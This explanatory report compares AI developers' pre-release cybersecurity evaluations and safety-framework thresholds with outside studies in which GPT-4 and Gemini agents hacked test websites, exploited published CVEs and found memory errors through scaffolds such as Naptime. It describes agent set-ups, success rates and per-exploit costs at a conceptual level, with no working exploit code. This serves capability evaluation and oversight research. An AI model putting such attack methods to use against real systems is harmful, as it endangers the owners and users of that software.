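# Software vulnerabilities found by outside researchers using released language models, compared with developers' pre-release tests

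## What it means for a model to find a vulnerability, and how developers test for it before release

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can read and write computer code. Some mistakes in code let criminals and spies break into other people's computers, so the companies that build the leading models test them for hacking ability before release and publish their conclusions. Since 2024, people outside those companies, some in universities or security firms and some working alone, have used models already on sale to find or exploit flaws in real software. Both the developers' tests and this outside work help show how well a developer knows what its model can do. Comparing them requires knowing some security terms and what the developers were testing for.

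### From a flaw to an attack

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do something its makers did not intend. Many of the most serious are memory errors. These are common in programs written in older languages such as C, where the programmer has to keep track of how much memory each piece of data has.

A login program might set aside eight bytes of memory for the user's name, one byte per letter. The next byte records whether the user is an administrator, 0 for no and 1 for yes. The program copies whatever the user types into the space for the name, without a length check because the programmer forgot to add one. "Margaret" fits, but a ninth character would overwrite the administrator byte.

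The vulnerability is the missing check, which a single line of code would repair. A tester who pastes in five thousand characters will overwrite nearby memory and crash the program. That input is a proof of concept. It shows that the flaw is real by triggering it, but the tester gains nothing. An exploit is code, or a series of steps, that uses the flaw to gain something. Here it would be a nine-character name whose last byte makes the person typing an administrator.

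Real exploits are rarely so easy. Modern operating systems randomise where a program's code and data sit in memory each time it starts, so an attacker can't know the layout in advance. They also prevent data from being run as code. Browsers confine their riskiest parts to a sandbox, a compartment with little access to the rest of the machine. Security people call software with many such defences "hardened", and an attacker who wants control of a hardened system usually needs several vulnerabilities, each of which makes it possible to exploit the next.

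A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers don't know about. Once it becomes public, it is called a one-day (or N-day) and usually gets a CVE, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. One-days are still useful to attackers because many machines run for months or years without the fix. For a model, the two are very different problems, because with a one-day somebody else has already found the flaw and often published a description of it.

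### Searching, recognising, sorting, exploiting

"The model found a vulnerability" can describe several different achievements, and the skills behind them come apart.

Searching for a vulnerability means starting with an entire body of code and no hint of where to look. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, has more than thirty million lines. A searcher has to choose which parts to examine, then work out how widely separated pieces of code interact. In the login example, the function that copies the name might be in one file and the code that should limit the name's length in another.

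Recognising a flaw in code that someone has already picked out is much easier than searching a whole codebase for one. If a researcher gives a model the fifty lines around a faulty copy operation and asks whether anything is wrong, the researcher has already done the searching, which is most of the work, even if headlines credit the model.

Whether a method is useful can also depend on how well it separates real vulnerabilities from false alarms. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, of which 10 contain a vulnerability, and a model recognises 80% of the flawed functions but wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. (These numbers are invented but not implausible.) It will report 8 real vulnerabilities and about 500 false positives, so fewer than 2 in 100 reports will be real. If the model flagged only 0.1% of the sound functions, it would report the same 8 vulnerabilities and about 10 false positives,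 few enough for a maintainer to check in a day or two. A test made up only of flawed code would give the model the same score in both cases, because it can't measure false alarms on sound code.

Building an exploit takes different skills from finding a vulnerability. The model has to work out exactly how the program lays out its memory, find a way around each defence, and make many attempts, correcting its approach after each failure. A model may spot a missing length check at once but be unable to exploit it. A model can also turn a published CVE into a working exploit without having searched for the vulnerability, so success with one-days is poor evidence that it could find a zero-day. For some real vulnerabilities, nobody ever builds a working exploit because the defences around them hold.

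Repeated attempts help far more on tasks where a correct answer is easy to recognize. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on one try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At *p* = 5%, fifty tries give a 92% chance. Testers call the share of tasks solved at least once in *k* tries pass@k. But somebody still has to work out which of the fifty answers is right. That is easy with an exploit, because the attacker either gets in or doesn't, and nearly as easy with a crash. A written report that a function "may be unsafe" provides no such check, so fifty of them mostly create more work for human reviewers.

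### The older automated method

Long before language models, security engineers used fuzzing to find memory errors without reading the code. Fuzzing means feeding a program masses of generated inputs until it crashes. The simplest fuzzers use random data. Better ones start from valid examples, such as ordinary image files, and alter them a little at a time. They track which parts of the program each input reaches, keep any input that reaches a new part, and alter that one next. Over millions of runs, this produces inputs that reach deeper into the code. Engineers usually compile the program with extra checks that halt it at the first illegal use of memory, because many memory errors do damage without causing an immediate crash.

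Fuzzing rarely produces false positives. Every crash comes with the input that caused it, which serves as a proof of concept. Google has run a free fuzzing service for important open-source projects since 2016, and it has found thousands of vulnerabilities.

A fuzzer has no information about what a program is for. It has difficulty getting past a check that random changes almost never satisfy, such as a checksum or a password. Someone also has to write a small adapter for each part of the program to be fuzzed, and parts without one go untested. Ordinary fuzzing will miss a flaw that lets one customer read another's invoices, because the program doesn't crash. A language model reads code and comments, and can in principle detect that a permission check is missing. A flaw that a model finds after years of heavy fuzzing is therefore better evidence of a new ability than one in code nobody had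 tested.

### What developers do before launch

Developers' pre-release assessments draw mainly on three sorts of test.

The oldest method is expert red teaming, a term from military exercises in which one side plays the enemy. The developer gives security specialists early access to the model, and they try to get its help with real tasks, such as explaining a flaw, writing an exploit or planning an intrusion. Experts can follow a promising lead and judge an answer that is half right. But the result is their opinion, which depends on who they were, how many days they had and which tools the model could use. The exercise is hard to repeat on the next model, and its result is hard for outsiders to check.

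A capture-the-flag challenge is a small system with a deliberately planted flaw and a secret string of characters, the flag, that only someone who exploits the flaw can read. A program can score thousands of attempts without human judgement, so the challenges are well suited to comparing models. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on such an exercise in August 2025 and its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. Unlike real software, though, each challenge is small, is certain to have a solution, and has a flag that confirms when the solver has succeeded. A capture-the-flag score therefore measures recognition and exploitation fairly well, search poorly, and false positives hardly at all.

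A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model must carry out a whole attack, from gaining initial access to moving through several machines and reaching a final goal. It tests whether an agent (the model plus its scaffold, the program that gives it tools, instructions and repeated turns) can plan, persist and recover when a step fails partway through. Many ranges rely on known weaknesses and stolen passwords, as many real intrusions do. An agent can therefore do well without discovering anything new, and a model that is very good at reading source code may get little chance to use that skill. Ranges also often lack defenders who notice the intruder and respond.

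By 2026 these tests had moved closer to real software. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company assessed its model Astra before release. The automated tests included ExploitBench, in which a model must produce working exploits for known vulnerabilities. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of the answers in its training data. It therefore built a second set from 20 serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that were not disclosed until June to August 2026. Experts then set the model against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, where it had to find the flaws itself before exploiting them. This is very close to what outside researchers do, so a developer that ran only puzzles and a simulated network before launch had measured something rather different.

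How hard testers try matters as much as which test they choose. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, through better prompts and tools, further training or more attempts. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for elicitation to match a likely adversary's effort. In a review that month, which is still on its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), the company acknowledged that some of its recent evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, which means making several attempts and keeping the best. It thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low.

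Developers' verdicts are not always a plain "below the threshold" or "above it". In December 2025, Axios reported, OpenAI was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach the High level of its framework. The following February it launched the first model that it later said it had "treated as High" in cybersecurity, a precaution that did not require it to establish that the model had the ability. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the next level, Critical, and by 1 September it had concluded that the model had. An outsider's later finding contradicts a verdict that a model is below a threshold much more strongly than a statement that the developer cannot rule out that the model has reached it.

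### The thresholds and their wording

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in a developer's safety framework, at which the developer must add extra safeguards. The three companies whose models appear most often in this history define their thresholds quite differently.

The cyber levels in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) are the most specific. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the work of finding vulnerabilities that matter in real operations and exploiting them. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before releasing a High model to the public. A model is Critical if, with tools and without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws of every severity and build working exploits for them across "many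 hardened real-world critical systems". It is also Critical if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal. For a Critical model, OpenAI requires safeguards during development too, and commits to halting further development until it has specified them.

Both levels concern what the model does with no person guiding it, and both are tied to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In the same document, OpenAI wrote that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like cybersecurity. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, criticises the High level as vague and the Critical level as extremely high. It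 also objects to the word "automating", because models might give human hackers an enormous boost well before they automate anything. That objection is a strong one here, because many of the outside findings came from a skilled person working with a model.

OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, it still judged Astra using the April 2025 definition of Critical.

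Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) has a single cyber threshold, "Cyber uplift level 1". A model reaches it by providing "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", measured against a world without generative AI. The threshold is defined by how much more damage attackers would do, which depends on the attackers and the defenders as well as on the model. It does not specify any hacking task, and capture-the-flag scores do not translate directly into an estimate of that damage.

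Google DeepMind runs what it calls early warning evaluations and sets an alert threshold that is meant to trigger before a model reaches the actual threshold. If a model triggers the alert but the company judges that it is still far from the actual threshold, the response may include moving the alert threshold. There is a decent reason for this, since an alert that every new model triggers no longer works as a warning, but it leaves the size of the safety margin to the company's judgement. Version 3.1 also introduced lower "tracked" levels for significant but less than severe risks, though none of these levels covers cyber.

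Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, lists four thresholds, none of which is for cyber capabilities. Two are for chemical and biological weapons, one is for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one is for automated research and development. Anthropic does test its models for hacking ability and describes the results in the system cards it publishes at launch, but no result on those tests could put a model over a threshold in the policy.

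Most of the launches between 2023 and early 2026 took place under older wording:

| In force | Developer | Cyber level | What a model had to be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 to April 2025 | OpenAI | High | Develop proofs of concept for high-value exploits against hardened targets with no human help, or carry out a whole operation from a detailed strategy |
| May 2024 to February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Autonomy 1 and enablement 1 | Fully automate opportunistic attacks on weakly secured organisations (autonomy), or let an amateur carry out sophisticated and severe attacks (enablement) |
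| February to September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Autonomy 1 and uplift 1 | Automate attacks much as before (autonomy), or cut the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more (uplift) |
| October 2024 to February 2026 | Anthropic | None | Cyber operations were an area to watch and test, with no level that triggered safeguards |

OpenAI's first framework also had Low and Medium levels, which OpenAI used in its 2024 assessments and dropped in version 2. The first framework defined the Critical level much as the current one does. Google DeepMind adopted its current cyber wording in September 2025.

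Under nearly all of these texts, a released model could help an expert find a zero-day in important software without crossing a threshold. The thresholds variously require "many" vulnerabilities, automation, or severe harm, and helping to find a single flaw in a file-sharing service meets none of these criteria. A developer could therefore truthfully report that a model was below the threshold a few weeks before an outsider truthfully reported that it had found a serious flaw. The threshold verdict alone will seldom show whether the developer knew the model could do this. Better evidence usually comes from the pages around the verdict, where the company describes which tasks it tried, which ones the model failed, and what it concluded from the failures.

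### Setting a verdict beside a finding

For each case, this report compares what the developer stated before launch, in its own terms and under the framework in force at the time, with what someone showed after launch. It describes the later results by task: recognising a flaw in chosen code, finding a zero-day by search, turning a one-day into an exploit, or carrying out a complete attack. Findings by Google's Big Sleep team, which hunts for vulnerabilities with Google's own models, count as in-house evidence.

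How much of the work people did matters just as much. They may pick the target, narrow it down to a few files, write the scaffold, discard false positives or finish the exploit by hand. A researcher who did all of that has shown that the model is a useful assistant. If the researcher gave the model one general instruction and got a working exploit, the model did nearly everything, and the developer's testers could have given it the same instruction before release.

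The last item is the time between launch and finding. A vulnerability found within days or weeks of launch, with ordinary tools, suggests that pre-release tests could have detected the ability. A finding a year later is weaker evidence, because scaffolds improve and people learn how to work with a model, so an old model may do things that nobody could have got it to do at launch. The publication date can also be well after the date of the finding, because researchers normally tell the maintainers first and publish once a fix is out, often about three months later.

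## 2023 to mid-2024: GPT-4's launch assessment and the one-day exploit studies

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, nine months before adopting its first safety framework, so it had no cyber threshold to judge the model against. Instead, it gave a short written account of what experts had managed to do with the model. According to the *GPT-4 System Card*, the model finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI then brought in more than fifty experts, in fields from chemistry to law, to look for dangerous abilities. Outside security specialists tried to use GPT-4 to find, assess and exploit vulnerabilities.

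Testers found that GPT-4 could explain some vulnerabilities if the source code was short enough to fit in its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, but it did poorly at building exploits for them. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was no better than existing tools at exploiting vulnerabilities and "less effective" than them at harder work such as finding new ones. OpenAI blamed the limited context window and hallucination, the tendency of models to state false things confidently. GPT-4 was more useful for drafting phishing emails and summarising logs. Overall, OpenAI judged its cyber abilities "not vastly superior" to those of earlier models, though it might make some steps of an attack cheaper.

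In the example OpenAI published, GPT-4 had to recognize vulnerabilities in code that the tester had already chosen. The tester pasted in a short program and asked for a list of vulnerabilities, and GPT-4 named five problems. One useful catch was a SQL injection, a flaw in which a program puts a visitor's input directly into a database command, allowing the visitor to rewrite the command.

The card doesn't give the number of security specialists, the hours they worked, the tasks they tried or how often GPT-4 succeeded. In other tests it describes, testers turned GPT-4 into an agent. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, connected it to a program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself, to test whether it could spread and gather resources on its own. The versions it tested could not. A chemistry expert gave GPT-4 five tools, including a web search, and used it to find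 chemicals for sale. The cybersecurity findings don't mention any such set-up, but GPT-4 did its most striking hacking as an agent a year later.

### Websites built to be hacked

Much of that later work came from the group of Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. In the first study, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (February 2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues set up 15 flaws on sandboxed websites and told GPT-4 to hack them. Their scaffold, which needed as few as 85 lines of code, gave GPT-4 a browser, a terminal, six public documents about web hacking and a prompt with instructions to be creative and to change strategy after a failure. They didn't tell the model which flaw a site had, and they limited each attempt to ten minutes.

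GPT-4 exploited 11 of the 15 flaws at least once in five attempts (73.3% at pass@5) and succeeded in 42.7% of single attempts. The older GPT-3.5 exploited one flaw, and eight open models, which anyone can download, exploited none. GPT-4 succeeded every time with a basic SQL injection and with cross-site request forgery (CSRF), in which an attacker tricks a logged-in user's browser into sending a request the user never intended. It failed all five attempts on the remaining four flaws, which were among the harder ones.

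The researchers then removed the documents and the detailed prompt, and GPT-4's success rate on the same websites fell to 13%. Someone who tested GPT-4 with a plain prompt and no documents would have measured less than a fifth of the ability it showed with both. This is probably the paper's most useful result for judging pre-release tests, because it is unclear from OpenAI's card how much effort its specialists put into their prompts.

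The group also tested GPT-4 on about fifty live websites, chosen because they looked old and neglected. It found one flaw, a cross-site scripting (XSS) vulnerability on a site that held no personal information. XSS lets an attacker plant code that runs in other visitors' browsers.

In *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites*, the security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) pointed out that free tools such as sqlmap had automated many of these attacks for years, and that the researchers had not run any of these tools for comparison. They had also described neither the test websites nor their prompts. Rohlf was right about the comparison, because without one the 73% success rate can't show that GPT-4 added anything to what free tools could already do. He also emphasized that GPT-4 found only one flaw across fifty live sites, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, since nobody knows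 how many of those sites had a flaw to find.

### Fifteen published flaws

In April the group moved on to real software. For *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) collected 15 known flaws in open-source programs, 14 from the CVE catalogue and one from a 2017 academic paper. Most were in web applications, including cross-site scripting (XSS) flaws in a WordPress plugin. One was in runc, which runs containers (sealed-off compartments for programs on a shared machine), and another in a Python package. Eight of the 15 had a severity rating of high or critical. The researchers kept only flaws that they could reproduce themselves, which ruled out closed-source products and programs that would no longer install. This probably tilted the set towards flaws that are simple to trigger.

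The agent took 91 lines of code and a prompt of 1,056 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The model received the CVE description of the flaw and could use a browser, a terminal, web search, a file editor and a code interpreter. It chose an action, read the result and then chose the next one. A person then checked whether each exploit had worked.

GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (86.7%) at least once in five attempts (pass@5), and succeeded in 40% of individual runs. Some attacks were long, including a successful one on a WordPress plugin that took 100 actions, 70 of them to navigate the site. For the flaw from the 2017 paper, the agent had to place a test order in an online shop and then write a program that exploited the timing of the shop's database.

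One of the agent's two failures was with Iris, a web application whose menus it couldn't operate. The other was with Hertzbeat, whose detailed advisory is in Chinese. Fang and colleagues suggested that the language may have confused the model. That seems doubtful, since GPT-4 later explained the same advisory to Rohlf in detail.

The other nine models, GPT-3.5 and eight open models, scored zero. The Register reported that the group had no access to GPT-4's main commercial rivals, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The open models were bad at using tools. In the February study, one of them, OpenChat 3.5, targeted the correct flaw in about a quarter of its attempts but never exploited any. It is therefore unclear whether the models failed because they knew too little about hacking or because they used the browser poorly. This time the researchers also ran two free security tools, ZAP and Metasploit,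 and neither found anything, though some of the flaws were of types these tools can't examine.

Without the CVE description, GPT-4 exploited only one flaw (7%), down from 13. TechSpot's headline about the study, *GPT-4 can exploit zero-day security vulnerabilities all by itself*, was therefore misleading. Fang and colleagues concluded that their agent was much better at exploiting vulnerabilities than at finding them.

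Another of their results fits that conclusion badly. Even without the description, GPT-4 identified the correct vulnerability in 33.3% of cases, which is five of the 15, but it exploited only one of those five. If exploitation were its strength, it should have succeeded with most of the flaws that it had identified. The description, or something the description led to, seems to have supplied more than the location of the flaw. Five cases are very few, though, and the researchers suspected that the agent was also running out of context. (They add that GPT-4 found 55.6% of the flaws published after its training data ended. There were 11 of those, and no whole number out of 11 gives 55.6%. Five out of nine does, so they may have counted only the nine that GPT-4 could exploit with the description.)

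### What an exploit cost

An average run used 347,000 input tokens and 1,700 output tokens. The input was much larger because the tools returned entire web pages for the model to read. At $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, a run cost $3.52, of which $3.47 was for input. Since 40% of runs succeeded, an attacker would need 2.5 runs on average for each success, at a cost of $8.80. Fang and colleagues compared this with the $25 cost of a human expert who charges $50 an hour and takes half an hour per flaw, which is 2.8 times as much.

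The comparison depends on the half hour, which is an estimate. At $50 an hour, $8.80 buys ten and a half minutes of an expert's time, so an expert who could find a ready-made exploit online and run it within ten minutes would be cheaper than GPT-4. The $8.80 also excludes the labor of installing the vulnerable software and checking the results. Still, the agent's price was likely to fall and the expert's was not, and one person can start a thousand agents at once.

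### Which GPT-4 the researchers tested

The April paper calls the model only "GPT-4" and gives its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, as 6 November 2023. The GPT-4 that OpenAI assessed in March 2023 can't have been trained on data from that autumn. OpenAI launched a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, on 6 November 2023, but its knowledge cutoff was April 2023. The researchers appear to have mistaken the launch date for the cutoff.

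The study's prices, $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, also match those of GPT-4 Turbo. The original GPT-4 cost $30 and $60. The researchers ran the model through the Assistants API, a service for building agents that OpenAI launched on the same day as GPT-4 Turbo. They almost certainly used GPT-4 Turbo, either the November 2023 version or the January 2024 update that the group named in its next paper.

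The mistake about the cutoff does little to weaken the study, because memorised answers can't explain much of the result. GPT-4 exploited nine of the 11 flaws that the researchers counted as too recent to be in its training data. All 11 date from 31 January 2024 or later, so they postdate both versions of the model. If the researchers used the November version, two more flaws, from July 2023, were also too recent.

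The difference between the models matters more for the comparison with the system card. OpenAI had named the small context window as one of two main reasons for GPT-4's weakness at hacking. The original model came in versions that held about 8,000 or 32,000 tokens, while GPT-4 Turbo held 128,000. OpenAI had also made GPT-4 Turbo better at calling tools. Turbo's launch announcement covered prices, features and copyright but contained no assessment of hacking ability. OpenAI's judgement of March 2023 may have been correct for the model its specialists used but out of date for GPT-4 Turbo, which it was selling a year later.

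The studies do suggest that OpenAI could have noticed the change. The April paper appeared five months after GPT-4 Turbo's launch, and its agent was 91 lines of code built on OpenAI's own service. A developer could have run the same experiment on older CVEs before launch.

### Had somebody already written the exploits?

Four days after The Register's article, Rohlf published a second critique, *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024). He reported finding public exploits for 11 of the 15 flaws. They were very simple, mostly a few lines long, and each was linked in the official US database entry for its CVE. The agent had web search, and Rohlf thought it had probably looked up the exploits and run them. In his view, this made GPT-4 an "intelligent scanner and crawler" and did not prove that it could write exploits.

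Rohlf also tested GPT-4 with only a CVE description, apparently the one for the runc flaw. It failed because the description omits a detail that the exploit needs and that the public exploits include. This was one attempt, and an agent with a terminal and five tries might have found the detail by trial and error. But Kang told The Register that the agents could follow links in CVE descriptions for more information, which lends Rohlf some support.

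Rohlf's count also limits his argument. He found public exploits for 11 of the 15 flaws, and GPT-4 failed on only two, so at least two of its 13 successes were on flaws for which he found no public exploit. One of these may well be the online-shop attack from the 2017 paper, which has no CVE entry. Copying therefore can't account for every success, though it could account for most of the 87%.

Outsiders couldn't settle the matter because Fang and colleagues didn't release the prompt, the agent's code or transcripts of its runs. They had shown their findings to OpenAI before publication, and OpenAI asked them not to release the prompts. The researchers offered to share the prompts on request. Rohlf thought the secrecy was pointless, since real attackers probably had similar tools already. OpenAI's request is understandable from a company worried about misuse, but it meant that the model's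 developer helped withhold evidence about what the model could do.

The transcripts would have shown whether the agent opened a page containing an exploit and how much of that exploit it changed. Rohlf also wanted to know whether the agent could read the vulnerable programs' source code, which the paper leaves unclear. The most informative experiment would have been to keep the CVE description and switch off web search, but the researchers removed the description and left search on. Without a CVE number or the name of the flaw, an agent has little to search for, so the fall from 87% to 7% would be expected whether GPT-4 could write exploits but not find flaws or could only look exploits up.

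Rohlf also wrote that there was "little evidence" that language models could discover or exploit complex or novel flaws. That was fair in April 2024 but is no longer true. Anthropic has since reported that its Claude Mythos Preview built eight working exploits on its own, working from 18 recent Firefox security patches.

### Teams of agents without a search engine

Kang's group came close to running the missing experiment in June 2024. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 no description of the flaws and no chance to look them up, and they checked by hand that the agents did not search for them online. The first version of the paper covered 15 flaws, and the March 2025 revision covers 14, all in open-source web applications and published between February and May 2024. The model was the January 2024 update of GPT-4 Turbo.

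"Zero-day" in the title means that the flaws were unknown to the model, although other people had already found and published all of them. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2024) wrote in *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities* that the models weren't finding new vulnerabilities. The agents were rediscovering old ones on websites that the researchers knew to be vulnerable. That is easier than a real search, in which there may be nothing to find, but much harder than following a CVE description.

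The researchers had noticed in April that a lone agent tended to settle on one kind of attack and never go back to try another. In their new scaffold, a planning agent explored the website and decided what looked promising. A manager agent then sent in specialists, each with its own prompt and five or six documents about its subject. There were six specialists, including one each for XSS, SQL injection and CSRF. If a specialist failed, the manager could send it back with better instructions or try a different one.

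The team exploited 42% of the flaws, about six of the 14, within five attempts (pass@5), and succeeded in 18% of single runs. Its success rate was twice that of a lone GPT-4 agent without the description at pass@5, and 4.3 times as high in single runs. A lone agent given the description reached roughly 76%. ZAP and Metasploit again scored zero, as did two large open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

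Most of the team's advantage came from its organisation. When the researchers removed the hierarchy and called specialists at random, the success rate in single runs fell to a thirteenth of its original level. Removing the documents cut the rate by about half. As with the February result, the same model looked weak or fairly capable depending on the system built around it.

In one detailed case, the team tested flusity, a program for managing websites, using a working login that the researchers had supplied. On its first run, the XSS specialist logged in but stopped with only a list of ideas. On the second, it found an XSS flaw, but not the one in the CVE catalogue. On the third, it found the catalogued flaw. The SQL specialist failed three times. The manager then gave the CSRF specialist a narrower target, the menus of the administration page, and it succeeded at once with a second catalogued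 flaw.

Another flaw, which both studies included, also bears on Rohlf's objection. It is in alf.io, a ticket-reservation system, and it exposes a secret key to anyone who visits a particular address. The April agent, which had the CVE description and web search, exploited it. The team of agents failed because nothing on the website mentions the address. Rohlf had written that the exploit seemed to consist of little more than a request to that address. For this flaw, at least, the April agent's success depended on information that someone else had published.

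The teams study therefore answers only half of Rohlf's criticism. He had argued that the April paper did not show GPT-4 capable of autonomous hacking "even for simple vulnerabilities". Zhu and colleagues' agents had about six successes with no description and no search engine, which is good evidence that it was capable. But these results do not support the 87% as a measure of skill at writing exploits. Zhu and colleagues too withheld their code and prompts, again because OpenAI had asked them to keep their agents confidential, so the evidence rests on their own reading of the transcripts. The sample of 14 flaws was also small, though the group later built a further benchmark, CVE-Bench.

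Each successful exploit cost nearly three times as much as in April. A run cost $4.39, so at an 18% success rate each exploit cost $24.40. The researchers estimated that a human expert would cost $75, assuming it takes an hour and a half to explore a website, so the agent still cost about a third as much.

### GPT-4 against the existing tools

OpenAI's system card had rated GPT-4 below existing tools at finding new vulnerabilities, and the teams study comes closest to testing that claim. GPT-4 Turbo in a good scaffold succeeded on about six of the 14 flaws, while two well-known tools, ZAP and Metasploit, succeeded on none. But one specialist in the scaffold could run ZAP itself, and the SQL specialist had sqlmap, which Rohlf had named in February. Nobody ran sqlmap alone, although three of the 14 flaws were SQL injections. The result shows that GPT-4 directing such tools did better than ZAP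 or Metasploit alone. It doesn't apply to the memory errors that fuzzers find, because every flaw in the set was in a web application.

OpenAI had repeated its low estimate in the meantime. On 14 February 2024, three months after GPT-4 Turbo went on sale, it announced that it had closed accounts linked to state-affiliated hackers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) describes its models as offering "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious cyber tasks. This statement is a fairer comparison for the three studies than the system card, because it covered the models then on sale.

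*How CS professor and team discovered that LLM agents can hack websites* (Adams, 2024) quotes Kang as saying that GPT-4 "doesn't unlock new capabilities an expert human couldn't do". He worried that agents would make hacking easier for non-experts. OpenAI's December 2023 framework did not measure that at its High level, which concerned hardened targets and whole operations. A ticketing system with an exposed key is not a hardened target, and GPT-4 could have exploited all 14 flaws without reaching High.

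## 2024: Google's Gemini evaluations and the Big Sleep discovery in SQLite

Google launched its first Gemini models in December 2023. It relied more on automated tests than OpenAI, whose account of GPT-4 rested on expert opinion. Google gave the Gemini 1.0 models a command line and capture-the-flag challenges. Ultra, the largest model, solved some entry-level challenges, but all the models struggled with those that required longer exploration and planning. In other tests, the models did badly at spotting vulnerabilities in the source code of single functions and at recognising code changes that fixed a security problem.

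Google described these tests as an early warning system that would show where it needed to invest in safety. It had no cyber threshold to compare the results with, because it didn't publish its first safety framework until May 2024.

That summer, *Gemma 2* (Riviere, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) reported detailed scores for Gemini 1.0 Ultra and its successor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, alongside those of Google's new, smaller open model. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind had designed the tests. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 62 of 76 challenges in InterCode-CTF, an easy set, while Ultra solved 28. On a harder set of Google's own, 1.5 Pro solved 4 of 13 and Ultra solved 3. Neither solved any of the 13 tasks based on Hack the Box, a training site for security professionals.

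Gemini 1.5 Pro did little better than guessing at detecting vulnerabilities. It answered 60% of the questions correctly on one set of functions, PrimeVul, and 58% on another, DiverseVul. It scored 51% on a version of PrimeVul that pairs each flawed function with the repaired one, so its answers hardly depended on whether the flaw was there. The paired test is demanding because a model can't do well just by learning what sort of code tends to have flaws.

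In October 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro found a serious vulnerability in SQLite, which is among the most widely used pieces of software in the world. Its test scores had suggested that it would not be much use for finding vulnerabilities, and it had not clearly improved on its predecessor, Ultra. It scored four points higher than Ultra on DiverseVul but three points lower on a set called SPI and seven points lower on one called SecretPatch.

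### Project Naptime

The people who got that result from Gemini also worked at Google. Google's Project Zero team has hunted for zero-days in popular software since 2014. In June 2024, two of its members, Glazunov and Brand (2024), described a scaffold they called Naptime, because they hoped it would let them nap while it did their jobs. The team had been building it since mid-2023.

Glazunov and Brand tried their system on CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark from Meta that includes small, computer-generated C++ programs with memory errors. Meta had concluded that language models did poorly on these programs and were unlikely, in their present state, to disrupt cyber attack or defence. Glazunov and Brand thought Meta had made the test unrealistically hard. The model was shown a whole source file and required to give a single string that would crash the program. It could not write out its reasoning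 or run the program.

In one of their examples, the program expects a number, then a length, then that many bytes of text, and a long enough text will overflow a buffer. Under Meta's rules, GPT-4 answered with four Bs and a long row of As. The program would have read the first four As as a length of more than a billion bytes, found only a few dozen bytes left, and rejected the input. GPT-4 seems to have understood that it needed an overflow, but it had no way to learn that the program would reject its input before the overflow could happen.

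Naptime gave the model four tools based on how human researchers work. A code browser shows the source of any function and everywhere the program uses it. A Python interpreter does arithmetic and builds complicated inputs, which models often get wrong without running code. A debugger runs the program with the memory checks that engineers use for fuzzing. It can pause the program at a chosen line and show what is in memory. The fourth tool lets the model give up or claim success, and if the model claims success, Naptime checks whether the program crashed.

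The check matters most, because it removes false positives without human effort. It also makes repeated attempts worthwhile. Glazunov and Brand had hoped a model would consider several hypotheses in one run, but found this highly inefficient, much as Kang's group had found that a single agent kept to one kind of attack. They therefore started many separate runs, each of which could pursue a different idea, and used the check to identify the successful ones.

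The table gives average scores, where 1.00 means the model solved every task. The memory-corruption figures come from a repaired version of the test. In many of the original programs, an ordinary input check could cause an easy crash that Meta had not intended, so the two researchers removed the check and ran everything again.

| Test and model | Meta's prompt, 1 try | Meta's prompt, 20 tries | Naptime, 1 try | Naptime, 20 tries |
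|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Buffer overflow, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Memory corruption, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Memory corruption, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.58 |

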